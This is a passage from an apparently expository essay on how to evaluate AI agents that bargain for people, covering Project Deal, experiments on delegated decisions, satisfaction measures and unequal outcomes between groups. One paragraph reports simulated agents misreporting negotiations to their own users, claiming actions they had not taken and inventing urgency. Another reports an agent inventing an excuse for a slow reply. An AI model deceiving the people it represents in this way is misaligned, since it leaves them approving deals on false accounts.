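| Conflicts of interest | The agent's maker gets 5% of the price from the seller | Often only the company knows |
| A counterfactual deal | A better agent would have paid $72 | Outside an experiment, this is an estimate |

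With that commission, the agent's maker earns $4.60 on a $92 sale and $3.60 on a $72 sale. Most buyers would want to know about the extra dollar before deciding how much to trust the price, though it doesn't prove that the agent went easy on the seller.

The buyer would learn more from the seller's $60 limit than from anything in the table, but the limit is his private information, and revealing it after the sale would hurt him if the two ever traded again. A list of recent prices for similar bicycles would give her a rougher idea without revealing his limit.

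The represented person should also get the facts from someone other than her agent. In the simulated negotiations of *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, agents with a user had to ask for consent before closing a deal, and the user could not see the agents' messages to each other. In 14.3% of these games, agents misreported the negotiation to their own user, claimed actions they had not taken, or pressed the user with made-up urgency. One agent reported an offer of $52 when the counterparty had offered $48. Language models played the users too, so we don't know how often real people would be deceived. But a user who approves a deal based on a false summary has not given informed acceptance, so an evaluator would do better to work from the original messages.

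### Project Deal

Project Deal is the best evidence so far on how real clients react, because the goods and the people were real. Anthropic ran it for a week in December 2025 and published the results in April 2026. Sixty-nine employees in the San Francisco office volunteered, each with a budget of $100. Afterwards, the company gave each person a gift card for $100 plus what they had earned from sales, minus what they had spent. Anthropic's model Claude interviewed each volunteer for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. The company then turned the answers into instructions for that person's agent.

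The agents traded on Slack, the company's messaging system. They posted listings, made offers and closed deals without checking back with the people they represented for approval. Anthropic says it wouldn't recommend this arrangement in the real world.

Four separate markets ran at once with the same people and goods. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's leading model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting either Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. People later met and swapped the goods based on the deals from only one market, which was one of the two all-Opus markets. They learned which market it was after filling in a survey.

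In the market that counted, the agents closed 186 deals from more than 500 listings, worth just over $4,000 in total. The comparison between the models draws mainly on the two mixed markets:

| Outcome | With Opus rather than Haiku | *p*-value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance of selling a listed item | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Sale price of 44 items that each model sold once | $3.64 higher | 0.011 |
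| Price when selling, same item | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price when buying, same item | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |

The *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the choice of model had no effect. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if its *p*-value is below 0.05, and the difference in the chance of making a sale narrowly misses that threshold. The last two rows come from one calculation that covers all 782 deals in the four markets and compares sales of the same item. The average price was $20.05, so the weaker model cost sellers about 13% of the average price and buyers about 12%.

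The price effects are less certain than the effect on the number of deals. Anthropic randomly assigned the models to people, but the agents chose whom to trade with. If Opus was better at finding keen buyers, some of the $2.68 came from better searching rather than tougher haggling. The difference hardly matters to the person represented, who gets the same money either way.

People could not make up for a weak model by asking it to be tough. Sellers who asked for aggressive bargaining sold their goods for roughly $6 more, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. After adjusting for asking prices, the researchers estimated the difference at around $1, which could be chance. Buyers who asked for aggressive bargaining did not pay less either.

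### Did people with the weaker agent notice?

According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals*, people with weaker agents "had no idea they were losing out". Anthropic wrote, more cautiously, that they didn't seem to notice. Either way, it matters what the participants knew when they answered the survey.

The survey showed people what their agent had bought and sold in all four markets, so they could compare each deal with up to three others. A real customer would almost never be able to do that. But they did not know which model had acted for them in which market, so they could notice a difference only from the results.

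Participants were surveyed and ranked the four sets of results from best to worst. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked the Opus results higher and 11 the Haiku results. If people had no preference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 34% of the time, so the ranking doesn't prove that they noticed a difference.

With only 28 people, the result doesn't settle whether they noticed the difference. Seventeen chose the Opus results, which fits any true share from about 40% to almost 80%. At least 20 would have had to choose Opus for the majority to be statistically significant. If 60% of such people really prefer the Opus results, a sample of 28 would detect that preference only 15% of the time. The chance rises to just over half if the true share is 70%, and to 91% if it is around 80%. An 80% chance of detecting a true share of 60% would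 require around 200 people.

The satisfaction ratings are inconclusive for a similar reason. Opus clients rated their deals 0.217 points higher on a seven-point scale, with a *p*-value of 0.378. Those two numbers imply a 95% range from about 0.3 points lower to 0.7 points higher, and a 0.7-point difference would be quite noticeable on this scale.

Fairness ratings averaged 4.05 for deals by Opus and 4.06 for deals by Haiku, but complaints from Haiku's clients could have cancelled out in the average. The scale ran from 1, unfair to one party, to 7, unfair to the other. Suppose that 1 means unfair to the buyer and 7 means unfair to the seller. Someone whose Haiku agent overpaid for a lamp and sold a desk too cheaply might rate the lamp deal 2 and the desk deal 6. Her average would be 4, the same as that of a person who thought both deals perfectly fair. Haiku was worse at both buying and selling,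 so its clients could have had both kinds of complaint. Recoding each rating as "unfair to me" or "unfair to the other person" would show whether the complaints cancelled out.

The losses were also small enough to overlook. With 186 deals among 69 people, the average person bought 2.7 items and sold 2.7. At $2.45 and $2.68 an item, a weaker agent would cost that person about $14 across five or six trades in second-hand goods. The ranking also covered everything the agent had done, not just the prices it got. Someone who got the snowboard they wanted from Haiku and a bag of ping-pong balls from Opus had good reason to prefer Haiku, whatever the prices.

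The participants also had reason to view the agents favorably, since they worked for the company that made them and had volunteered to take part. Of the 69 participants, 61 started the survey and 52 finished it. We don't know whether the 17 who didn't finish were less happy with their agents. Most respondents said they would take part again, and 46% said they would pay for such a service.

People who compared results without labels showed a weak and uncertain preference for the stronger model's. Nobody told them before the survey which results came from the smaller model, Haiku, and then asked whether they still accepted those deals. Their answers also had no effect on which goods they swapped, and none of Haiku's deals were carried out.

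### Deciding before the offer and deciding on the spot

Even a person who knows all the terms may give different answers at different times. In *Social decisions and fairness change when people's interests are represented* (2018), de Melo, Marsella and Gratch tested this with the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split 20 tickets for a $30 lottery, and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, neither gets any tickets. They also used the impunity game, a variant in which the proposer keeps their own share even after a refusal.

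In the second of four experiments, every participant received an unfair offer of two or three tickets. Some responded directly, while others had filled in a form beforehand telling a computer agent which possible offers to accept. People who responded directly accepted 62% of the unfair offers, and those who had instructed an agent accepted 39%.

A third experiment added people who decided in advance but had no agent. In 2017, de Melo, Marsella and Gratch had also tried a version in which participants instructed another person (*Increasing Fairness by Delegating Decisions to Autonomous Agents*). The acceptance rates below are averages over the two games.

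| Experiment | Answered directly | Instructed an agent | Other advance decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2017, 145 people | 53% | 37% | 38%, instructed a person |
| 2018, second experiment, 198 people | 62% | 39% | none tested |
| 2018, third experiment, 300 people | 60% | 45% | 46%, no representative |

The effect therefore seems to come from deciding in advance and has little to do with computers. De Melo and colleagues suggest that people who have to plan for every possible offer look for a consistent rule and fall back on fairness. These agents only followed the form, and the proposers were scripts that the participants believed were real people or their agents. A modern agent with vague instructions might not produce the same effect, because its user never goes through the possible offers one by one.

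The fourth experiment was closer to ordinary bargaining. Ninety-six people tried to sell a batch of mobile phones to a buyer who never offered more than about a fifth of the points available. Of those who had instructed an agent, 23% reached a deal, compared with 44% of those who bargained themselves. Anyone who didn't reach a deal got no tickets.

It isn't clear whether the advance answer or the later one should count. People who decide in advance can consider the whole range of offers without pressure. Proposers might also make better offers if they knew that agents would refuse unfair ones, which is why de Melo and colleagues expect such agents to make society fairer. Their experiments didn't test that prediction, because the proposers were scripted and could not react to a refusal, so people who refused only gave up tickets.

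However, a person with an actual offer in front of her can see what refusing it would cost. Suppose the bicycle buyer tells her agent never to pay more than $80, and the seller won't go below $92. The agent walks away, and she pays $100 at the shop. The next morning she wishes the agent had accepted $92, because her rule cost her $8.

The rule a person sets in advance is the right standard for judging her agent's conduct, because the agent had nothing else to go on. Her answer once she knows the facts is better evidence of whether the result served her. If the two often conflict, people are probably giving their agents stricter limits than they want, and the agents should ask before rejecting a deal.

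In the first experiment in the 2018 paper, however, people who proposed a split offered an average of 7.27 tickets to someone they thought was deciding in person and 6.34 to someone with an agent. A represented person may therefore get a worse offer, whatever her own standards for accepting one.

### How a yes or a no can mislead

Adam Galinsky and colleagues reported in 2002 that negotiators were less satisfied with a deal when the other side accepted their first offer immediately. A buyer's agent that opens at $62 and gets an immediate yes has won $38 of the $40 surplus, but its client may wonder why it didn't open at $50. Another client, whose agent bargained for six rounds and paid $92, may feel she got good value. Showing clients the full exchange could therefore make the agent that got the better price look worse.

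The client's disappointment is reasonable, though. A quick yes is evidence that a lower offer might have worked, but without other information she can't tell how much lower. If she learns that similar bicycles rarely sell for less than $60, she can see that she couldn't have saved much more. The finding is a good reason not to show her the messages without comparable prices.

A yes can be just as unreliable. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people to choose the more attractive of two photographed faces, then secretly handed them the other photograph. Many didn't notice and explained why they had chosen the face they had rejected. Psychologists call this choice blindness. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) used the same trick on 50 people who were comparing pairs of texts. It presented a rejected text as the one they had chosen and asked them to write down their reasons.

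A represented person is in an even weaker position, since she didn't make the choice. If an app tells her that it has bought "your bicycle" at "your price", she may come up with reasons why the purchase was sensible. An evaluator should therefore put little weight on the reasons people give. It is safer to show people several possible deals and have them choose before they learn which one is theirs. The ranking in Project Deal worked roughly like this, which was a strength of the survey, although the survey was too small. Hiding the models' names also helped, because some people would mark down any deal they knew came from a cheaper model.

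A different worry is that people accept a poor result more readily if they think the process was fair, as research on procedural justice has repeatedly found. Part of a fair process is interactional fairness, meaning how the decision-maker treats people. *Interactional Fairness in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Binkyte, 2025) divides it into interpersonal fairness (respect and a dignified tone) and informational fairness (a clear, honest and adequate explanation).

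Binkyte had AI agents divide ten tokens. The proposing agent offered a 5:5, 6:4 or 7:3 split, was either respectful or dismissive, and either gave reasons or didn't. Tone and explanation affected whether the other agent accepted, even when the split stayed the same. The agents deciding whether to accept were all language models, so the experiment doesn't directly show how people would respond, but its design would work with human clients.

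If people respond in the same way, a company could raise its approval rate by teaching its agent to write charming reports about bad deals like the $92 bicycle. But people have good reason to care about how a representative treats them, and an honest explanation has some value even when the price is bad. An evaluation can therefore measure treatment separately and give every client the facts in the same plain wording. Any difference in acceptance between two agents would then come from something other than their reports.

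### The Subjective Value Inventory

A single question about satisfaction can't separate how people feel about the price from how they feel about their treatment. The Subjective Value Inventory, which Vaccaro and colleagues had counterparties fill in, has separate questions for each. Jared Curhan, Hillary Anger Elfenbein and Heng Xu published it in 2006. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026) describes its four dimensions, listed below with questions that would suit a represented person.

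| Dimension | What it covers | Possible question for the bicycle buyer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Instrumental outcome | The terms of the agreement | Are you satisfied with the price? |
| Self-perception | Feeling competent | Did the agent act in a way you would be comfortable with yourself? |
| Process | Whether the procedure was fair | Did it reach the price fairly? |
| Relationship | Trust and rapport with the other side | Would you gladly deal with this seller again? |

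The second question needs the most rewording, because the original is meant for people who did the bargaining. A client who didn't bargain has no tactics of her own to be proud or ashamed of, but she can still be embarrassed by what an agent did in her name. In Project Deal, an agent arranging a day out with a colleague's dog made up an excuse for its slow reply, saying it had been busy moving house.

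Some people care less about price than about the other dimensions. One participant in Project Deal told Claude that he was trading with colleagues and wanted them to think of him as nice, not as a haggler. If his agent had got another $5 from a colleague, it would have raised his score on the first question but might have ruined his score on the fourth.

The questionnaire still measures only how the deal seems to the person who fills it in. A buyer who doesn't know about the $60 may give high marks on all four questions. The questionnaire is more useful if she answers it both before and after she learns the facts, because the evaluator can then see which answers changed. Language models should not fill it in for her, because they were only a rough guide even to what human counterparties thought of the MIT agents.

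### Ask, disclose, ask again

These pieces can be combined into a test. It would suit a marketplace like Project Deal if the rules were changed to let people back out before they swapped the goods.

1. Both sides agree beforehand that either may cancel within, say, two days. The organiser pays compensation to anyone whose counterparty cancels.
2. Each person sees the terms and nothing else. They say whether they accept the deal, and fill in the questionnaire.
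3. A random draw decides what each person learns next. One group gets the refused offers, another the agent's quality and any conflict of interest, another a range of counterfactual prices, and another all of these. A control group gets a message of the same length with no new facts.
4. Everyone answers the same questions again.
5. The organiser cancels the deals of those who want to withdraw.

The control group is necessary because some people will change their minds overnight even without learning anything new. Suppose that 95% of each group accept at first. Later, 93% of the control group still accept, but only 81% of the group that was told all the facts. Disclosure then accounts for 12 points of the second group's 14-point fall, and time for the other two. The organiser would need about 200 people in each group to reliably detect a difference between 90% and 80%.

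Step 5 makes the answers more serious. People can complain about a price in a survey without consequence, but a bicycle buyer who cancels has to go to the shop and pay $100. The shop must also still have the bicycle. If the fallback is gone before the buyer can withdraw, the buyer has no real chance to do so, whatever their legal rights.

Almost any price inside the bargaining range can pass this step, which is also the weakness of using no deal as a baseline. A buyer who cares only about money would keep the bicycle at $92 even if she thought the price outrageous.

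Some people would cancel anyway. Once the buyer knows both limits, she is in much the same position as a player in the ultimatum game who has been offered 20% of the money. de Melo and colleagues note that people usually reject offers of about that size. Cancelling would cost her $8 and the seller $32. But she may be less angry than that player, because the seller's agent won the price by bargaining instead of announcing it.

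Offering people money to cancel would measure how much they value the deal, as well as whether they accept it. The organiser asks each person for the smallest sum that would make them give up the deal, then draws a sum at random. If the draw is at least as high as the person's answer, the organiser cancels the deal and pays out the amount drawn. People do best by answering honestly, because their answer affects only whether they cancel, not how much they receive. A buyer who thinks only of money would say $8. If she says $8 before the disclosure and $3 after it, learning about the seller's limit has lowered the deal's value to her by $5. If she would pay to get out of the deal, her answer is negative.

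If a client who knows the facts would demand a lot of money to cancel a deal, that doesn't prove the agent bargained well, because the client may have had poor alternatives. A seller who could otherwise only scrap his bicycle for nothing would demand about $61 to cancel a sale at $61, while one with a $60 offer from a dealer would demand about $1. Evaluators who compare agents by these amounts, or by how many clients cancel, therefore need to compare clients with similar alternatives.

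## Which groups of people lose out?

Comparing clients with similar alternatives makes a comparison between agents fairer, but the result is still an average, and an average can hide people who did badly. Suppose 100 people stop bargaining for themselves and start using an agent. Seventy of them gain $10 per deal compared with before, and thirty lose $5. The average gain is

(70 × $10 − 30 × $5)/100 = $5.50

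The agent's maker could honestly advertise that figure, but its meaning depends on whether the same thirty people lose each time. If the losses fall at random, everybody has a 30% chance of losing $5 on any deal, and a person who makes ten deals can expect to end up $55 ahead. If the same thirty people lose every time, perhaps because the agent handles their language poorly, each of them is $50 behind after ten deals. One round of deals looks the same in both cases, so an evaluator has to know something about the people or follow them over several deals to tell which case it is.

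A group can also fall behind without losing money. If tenants with a cheap agent save $2 on rent and everyone else saves $10, the first group is better off than before, but the others may now outbid them for the better flats.

### Four causes and how to detect them

The bicycle buyer could do worse than other buyers for at least four reasons, and each needs a different comparison.

| Cause | In the bicycle sale | Comparison that would reveal it |
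| --- | --- | --- |
| Weaker agent | Her phone runs a small free model | Assign agents to people at random |
| Poorer instructions | She forgets to mention the shop's $100 price | Run everyone's instructions on the same model, against the same counterparties |
| Worse treatment by the other side | The seller's agent holds out for more after seeing her name | Repeat the negotiation and change only the name |
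| No agent | She haggles by hand against the seller's agent | Give agents to a random half of such people, and compare both halves with pairs of people who bargain without agents |

People with little money may have a cheaper agent, less time to instruct it and no second shop nearby. Each of these would raise the price they pay for a bicycle, so a raw price gap between two groups doesn't show how much each cause contributes.

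### What a weaker agent costs

*The Automated but Risky Game* measures how much money people lose by having the weaker agent. The researchers drew 50 products at random from a list of 100 real cars, electronic devices and homes. Both agents saw the retail price, but only the seller's agent saw the wholesale cost, which GPT-4o had estimated. The buyer's agent had a budget and instructions to pay as little as possible. It made the first offer, and the two haggled for up to 30 rounds. The researchers tested each product with five budgets, from 20% above the retail price down to 20% below the wholesale cost. At that lowest budget, the right result is no deal.

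Nine models played both buyer and seller against each other and against themselves. OpenAI's o3 got the largest discounts as a buyer and gave away little as a seller, while GPT-3.5 was the weakest in both roles. But o3 closed relatively few deals, and GPT-4.1 made the highest total profit, 13.3 times as much as GPT-3.5.

To estimate how much users lose, the researchers treated DeepSeek-R1 as the strong agent and three other models as weak ones. They compared the 39 negotiations that every pairing completed.

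| Buyer's agent | Seller's agent | Discount from retail price | Price paid, against two strong agents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.1% | same |
| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0% | about 2% higher |
| Qwen2.5-7B | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.1% | about 2% higher |
| Qwen2.5-14B | DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | about 1% higher |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 17.4% | about 14% lower |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-7B | 13.1% | about 8% lower |
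| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-14B | 11.3% | about 7% lower |

The paper describes the last three rows as lost profit, but the percentages are drops in price, and the drop in profit is larger. If a seller's goods cost $80 and sell for $86 instead of $100, the seller loses 14% of the price and 70% of the profit. The buyers' losses also look small as a share of the full price, but GPT-3.5's buyers lost about half of the discount that a strong agent would have won.

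These are rough estimates. The average price was about $1.4 million, so the homes dominate the last column. The estimates also leave out any sale that a weak agent failed to close, because they count only deals that every pairing completed.

Sellers had more to lose from a weak agent than buyers did. When GPT-3.5 was the seller's agent, the choice of buyer's agent changed the discount by at most 2.6 percentage points, but when GPT-3.5 was the buyer's agent, the choice of seller's agent changed it by as much as 14.9 points. Someone who sells a car through a free app with a weak agent may therefore lose more than someone who buys one that way.

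The models made different mistakes for clients with low and high budgets. Qwen2.5-7B agreed to prices above its client's budget in 11.8% of cases and GPT-3.5 in 6.3%, compared with 0.4% for GPT-4o-mini. This happened only to clients whose budgets were below the retail price. Clients with high budgets paid more, with an average discount almost nine points smaller at the top of the budget range than at the bottom. Part of that gap is probably arithmetic, since a buyer who can't afford the retail price can only buy at a discount. But several agents with high budgets paid more than the retail price, often after the seller had asked for the budget and the agent had revealed it. A budget isn't the same as an income, and a rich client who knows about this weakness can state a lower budget.

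The newest of these models came out in April 2025, and GPT-3.5 dates from 2022. The strongest models have since stopped making the crudest errors. In Liang and Xu's supply-chain study, only the weaker models accepted contracts that lost money for their own side. But the gap between strong and weak agents persists in newer models. In Anthropic's Project Deal, the weaker model cost its clients about an eighth of the average price.

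### The gap is not the gain from upgrading everyone

Random assignment shows how far the clients of weak agents fall behind the clients of strong ones, but not what would happen if everybody had a strong agent. Suppose a strong agent wins $24 of the $40 bicycle surplus and a weak one gets $16. If the client with the weak agent switches to a strong one, each side gets $20. She gains $4, the other side loses $4, and the surplus is still $40.

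Liang and Xu distinguish the value that an agent creates, the value it hands to its counterparty, and the value it destroys through delay or bad contracts. If weak agents only hand value over, giving everyone a better agent would close the gap between the groups without making the average person richer. But if they also destroy value, for instance by overlooking the seller's spare lock, the two sides could both gain from better agents. An experimenter could separate the two effects by running several markets with different shares of strong agents, say 10%, 50% and 90%, and comparing both the total gains and the gap between the groups.

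### The same car with different instructions

People with equally good agents can still get unequal results, because someone has to tell each agent what to do. In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra studied this with bargaining over a used Toyota Camry. Each participant wrote one strategy for a buying agent and another for a selling agent, and could test both as often as they liked. Without a deal, the seller could trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so there was a surplus of $4,000 to divide. Participants earned a $1 bonus for every $1,000 of surplus their two agents won on average. Other participants bargained over the same car in person, in real time.

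In a real market, a seller who gets less may have wanted a quick or friendly sale. Here the experimenters assigned everyone the same goal, so differences in what people wanted should not have affected the results.

Results varied at least as much between agents as between people, even though the agents had identical goals and similar software. Ellmo's *Your buyer is becoming an agent* (2026), a blog post by a company that sells simulations of AI shoppers, gives figures that appear to come from this experiment. It reports that the spread was 16.5% higher among agents than among people, and that people split the surplus evenly 35% of the time and agents 14%. Imas explained in a podcast interview, Empiricrafting's *Alex Imas*, that people who haggle tend to follow a norm of splitting the difference, which keeps their results close together. Agents did not follow this norm unless their instructions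 mentioned it.

Each agent negotiated with many counterparties, so the researchers could separate the effect of the person who wrote its instructions from the luck of a single negotiation. Measured personal characteristics explained about 17% of the variation in results, while a numerical summary of the instructions' wording explained 63%. Using better models made little difference, which seems to conflict with Project Deal. The results may differ because these participants wrote detailed strategies, whereas the volunteers in Project Deal gave a short interview.

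*Agentic Interactions* (2026) found that the gender and personality of the people who wrote the agents' instructions helped predict the results, although the agents had no information about those people. Some of these patterns were the reverse of those among people who bargained in person. A group's results in face-to-face bargaining are therefore a poor guide to how its agents will do.

Gender accounts for no more than the 17% that all the measured characteristics explain together, but a small share of the variation can still mean a noticeable gap. If two groups are equally large and membership explains a share *R*² of the variation, the gap between their averages is

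gap = 2 × √*R*² × standard deviation

If the standard deviation of the results is $1,000, a trait that explains only 1% of the variation corresponds to a gap of 2 × 0.1 × $1,000 = $200 per car.

The researchers define machine fluency as the ability to write instructions that make an agent pursue one's goal. It varied from person to person and depended partly on the writer's traits. Being confident does not make someone fluent. MIT Sloan reports that many entrants in the MIT competition run by Vaccaro and colleagues wrongly assumed that a ruthless agent would do best.

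The economist Andrey Fradkin, who co-hosts the podcast, doubts that the used-car results will carry over to real markets. He expects personal assistants to hand the bargaining to specialist agents, which would depend much less on how a client phrases things. Imas largely agreed. He described the experiment as proof that such differences can occur, rather than as a forecast, and said designers can try to prevent them. The results apply more directly to someone who types her own instructions into a general-purpose assistant.

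### Worse treatment by the other side

Even a person with a good agent and clear instructions can get a bad deal if the other side treats people like her differently. Human sellers have long done this. In 1995, Ian Ayres and Peter Siegelman published results from more than 300 paired tests at new-car dealers in the Chicago area. In each pair, a white man and a tester who was Black, female or both visited the same dealer separately and followed the same bargaining script. Dealers' final offers to Black men were about $1,100 higher than those to white men, while offers to Black women were about $400 higher and offers to white women about $90 higher. Some evidence suggested that dealers were guessing which customers would pay more, but the evidence overall didn't clearly favour any single explanation.

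Human bargaining does not always produce such gaps. *People prefer negotiating with women over men, study suggests* (Dolan, 2026) reports research in which women got the same financial results as men and left their counterparts more satisfied. The human baseline depends on the setting, so an evaluator has to measure it.

How we judge an agent also depends on the baseline. Suppose an agent-run car market charged Black clients $300 more than white clients with the same instructions. That would be discrimination, but the gap would be about $800 smaller than the one Black men faced at car dealers in 1995. An agent might remove the gap by withholding its client's identity, at least until a name, an address or a turn of phrase reveals it.

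Paired tests are much easier to run on software than on car dealers. Ayres and Siegelman had to train testers and send them out in person, whereas a researcher can repeat a negotiation with software a thousand times, changing only the name. In the same podcast, Empiricrafting lists such large-scale auditing as a reason why discrimination may be easier to detect in AI models than in people. Alejandro Salinas, Amit Haim and Julian Nyarko applied the method to GPT-4 and other models in 2024. They asked for advice about a named person in situations such as buying a car, and changed only the name. The advice tended to disadvantage people with names common among women and racial minorities, and it was worst for names common among Black women. The models gave advice and did not bargain, so a test of negotiating agents would have to compare the final prices.

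Other studies give the agents themselves a personality or a gender. In the simulated price bargaining of *Exploring Big Five Personality and AI Capability Effects in LLM-Simulated Negotiation Dialogues* (2025), agreeableness and extraversion affected the outcomes. This does not establish that agreeable people get better or worse deals, because simulated results may not carry over to real users. *Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions* (2026) compared simulated hiring negotiations with ones that involved real users. Personality dominated the results in the simulations, but with real users its effect mostly faded and the AI system's characteristics mattered more. A model told to act as a timid woman may mainly reproduce associations with timid women in its training data.

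An agent's assigned gender could affect how people respond to it. *AI's assigned gender affects how we interact with it* (Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri, 2025) cites evidence that assigned gender can influence, for example, people's willingness to donate money, and that gender stereotypes extend to computers with male or female voices. If a man's agent speaks with a woman's voice, the counterparty might therefore treat him as they would a woman. A good paired test would vary the client's gender and the agent's gender separately.

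Using an agent can also lead to worse treatment. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (2026), the experimenters changed only the label on a player. Human proposers offered an average of 3.30 points to opponents labelled "Human" and 2.37 to opponents labelled "AI", 28% less. Players labelled as AI still got less when the description said that the AI was acting for a person. De Melo and colleagues had found a similar but smaller difference in offers of lottery tickets. People who need an agent because of a disability or a language barrier can't avoid this penalty by bargaining for themselves.

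### People without an agent

If agents start choosing what people buy, they may pass over sellers without AI tools before any bargaining begins. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, tested whether language models prefer items described by a language model. They collected human-written texts about 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, and had five models write their own versions. The same models then chose between a human-written and a model-written description of the same item, with each pair shown in both orders. Human judges made some of the same choices without knowing who had written each description.

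| Item and writer of the AI version | Models chose the AI version | People chose the AI version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Product, GPT-4 | 89% | 36% |
| Product, GPT-3.5 | 66% | 29% |
| Paper, GPT-4 | 78% | 61% |
| Paper, GPT-3.5 | 60% | 49% |
| Film, GPT-4 | 70% | 58% |
| Film, GPT-3.5 | 56% | 57% |

The human column is included to check whether the models' texts were simply better. If they were, people should have preferred them about as often as the models did. The difference between the columns is very large for products and disappears for films described by GPT-3.5. But the study used only 13 human judges, six for each type of item, and they were research assistants rather than shoppers.

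A seller who writes his own bicycle advertisement could therefore lose most of his potential buyers to a neighbour who had a model write hers. To avoid this, he would have to pay for access to a good model, a cost Laurito and colleagues call a "gate tax". They regard it as unjust both to those who pay it and to those who can't. The table also suggests that a cheap model gives a seller only part of the advantage, since the models chose GPT-4's product descriptions much more often than GPT-3.5's.

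Yu (2025), in *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, objects that the texts carried no authorship labels, so the models may not have been reacting to AI authorship. The seller loses the sale whether the models recognize AI writing or prefer a certain style, but the distinction matters more to anyone who wants to fix the problem. Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025), in *Reply to Yu et al*, point out that the human texts were real and that professionals had often written the product descriptions, so an ordinary person's advertisement might do even worse against a model's.

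A model might also favour its own writing, and a seller would then need a different text for each buyer's agent. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) re-analysed the data and found no clear sign of this. Models chose their own texts 1.9 percentage points more often than the general appeal of each text and the habits of each chooser would predict (95% interval: −0.8 to 4.6). All five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions between 77% and 95% of the time. The main divide is therefore between sellers with and without a good writing model, and the model's brand seems to matter little. All five models date from 2024 or earlier, so the size of the preference may have changed.

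Most experiments on bargaining can't detect this kind of exclusion. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), from Microsoft, notes that earlier research mostly used single-task markets or pairs of agents. A test that starts with two parties already talking leaves out any seller whom no agent contacts. To include these sellers, an evaluator has to start with everyone who had something to sell and count those who got no offers as having gained nothing.

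### The outvoted and the outsiders

Some people have to live with a bargain that their wishes did not influence. In the earlier example, three of the ten tenants were about to move out and got nothing when their agent chose new heating over a $40 rent cut. The average benefit was still $42 a month, because the seven who stayed valued the heating at $60 each.

A better agent might have found a deal that suited everyone. Compared with the rent cut, the heating gives the seven stayers $20 more each, or $140 in total, and costs the three movers $40 each, or $120 in total. If each stayer paid about $17 a month into a fund for the movers, the movers would get their $40 and each stayer would still be almost $3 ahead. Evaluators of a group's agent should therefore report the worst-off member's gain and check whether the agent looked for such compensation.

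Any member of a group will sometimes be outvoted, but if the same three tenants lose on the heating, the parking spaces and the repairs, they would probably do better with their own agent. An evaluator can notice this only by adding up each member's gains over several bargains. American trade unions owe such members a duty of fair representation, but a tenants' app may have no such duty.

People outside a bargain have no say in it. Suppose agents for a factory and a haulage company agree on night deliveries, which save the two companies $200 a night. The lorries wake 50 neighbours, each of whom would pay $5 for a quiet night, so the neighbours' total loss is $250 a night, more than the companies save.

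*total effect* = $200 − 50 × $5 = −$50

The deal can still be Pareto efficient and realise all the possible surplus, because those measures count only the two companies unless somebody adds the neighbours to the calculation. Buyers would be outsiders in the same sense if the agents of rival shops kept prices high together.

Other outsiders are harder to identify. When a strong agent gets the bicycle first, the person who would otherwise have bought it misses a bargain without knowing it. In Project Deal, some of the extra deals that the stronger model closed may have come at other participants' expense. Pressure on prices can also spread. Agents let companies bargain with suppliers once too small to be worth a negotiator's time, and Liang and Xu warn that this spreads systematic errors, as well as gains, across many transactions. If a small supplier lowers its price by 5% and makes up for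 it by cutting its drivers' hours, part of the buyer's saving comes out of the drivers' wages.

To measure such effects, a company could introduce its agent in some districts before others, in random order, and compare noise, wages or prices across the districts. The comparison would also show any ways the agent helps outsiders, such as when one tenant's agent negotiates a roof repair that benefits the whole building.

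### How small samples hide a group's losses

Suppose 200 people use an agent, 20 of them belong to a minority, and the minority really does get $5 less per deal. If individual gains have a standard deviation σ of $20, the smallest gap that a study would detect 80% of the time is about

2.8 × σ × √(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂) = 2.8 × $20 × √(1/20 + 1/180) ≈ $13

The study would detect the real $5 gap less than one time in five. It could accurately report "no significant difference between groups", but the minority would learn almost nothing from that. Reporting the range would be more honest, because an observed gap of zero would be compatible with a true gap anywhere from $9 in the minority's favour to $9 against it.

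If minority members make up 10% of the sample, a study needs about 1,400 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a $5 gap between groups. With groups of equal size, it needs about 500. Recruiting extra members of the smaller group is therefore much cheaper than enlarging the whole study. Testing whether a weak agent hurts one group more than another is harder, because detecting a $5 difference between two groups' losses takes roughly four times as many people as detecting a $5 gap between two groups of equal size.

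In a comparison between men and women, the sample size is the number of people who wrote instructions, not the number of negotiations. The MIT competition produced more than 180,000 negotiations, but fewer than 300 people had written the instructions. Żatuchin's re-analysis shows how misleading the larger count can be. When he treated almost 22,000 choices as independent evidence, the models seemed to favour their own writing, and the probability of such a result arising by chance was less than one in a thousand. When he accounted for only five models having made all the choices, the probability rose to 14%. He recommends that future studies add more models before they add more trials.

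Testing many groups, however, raises the risk of finding a gap that isn't real. An evaluator who makes 20 independent comparisons at the usual 5% threshold has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm, even if every group does equally well. Statistical corrections reduce that risk, but they also make real gaps harder to detect. Most of the effects in *Choose Your Agent* were not significant after such a correction. It therefore makes sense to name in advance a few groups that are likely to have weak agents or face worse treatment, and to recruit enough people from each to detect a gap.

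### Unfair gaps and different wishes

An evaluator who has established that a gap exists still has to decide whether it is a problem. The participant in Project Deal who wanted his colleagues to think he was nice may have earned less than a tougher seller and been content with that. If one group cares more about a quick or friendly sale, its lower prices may reflect good representation. To check, an evaluator can give agents for both groups the same mandate and see whether the gap disappears. Any gap that remains must have a cause other than the mandates.

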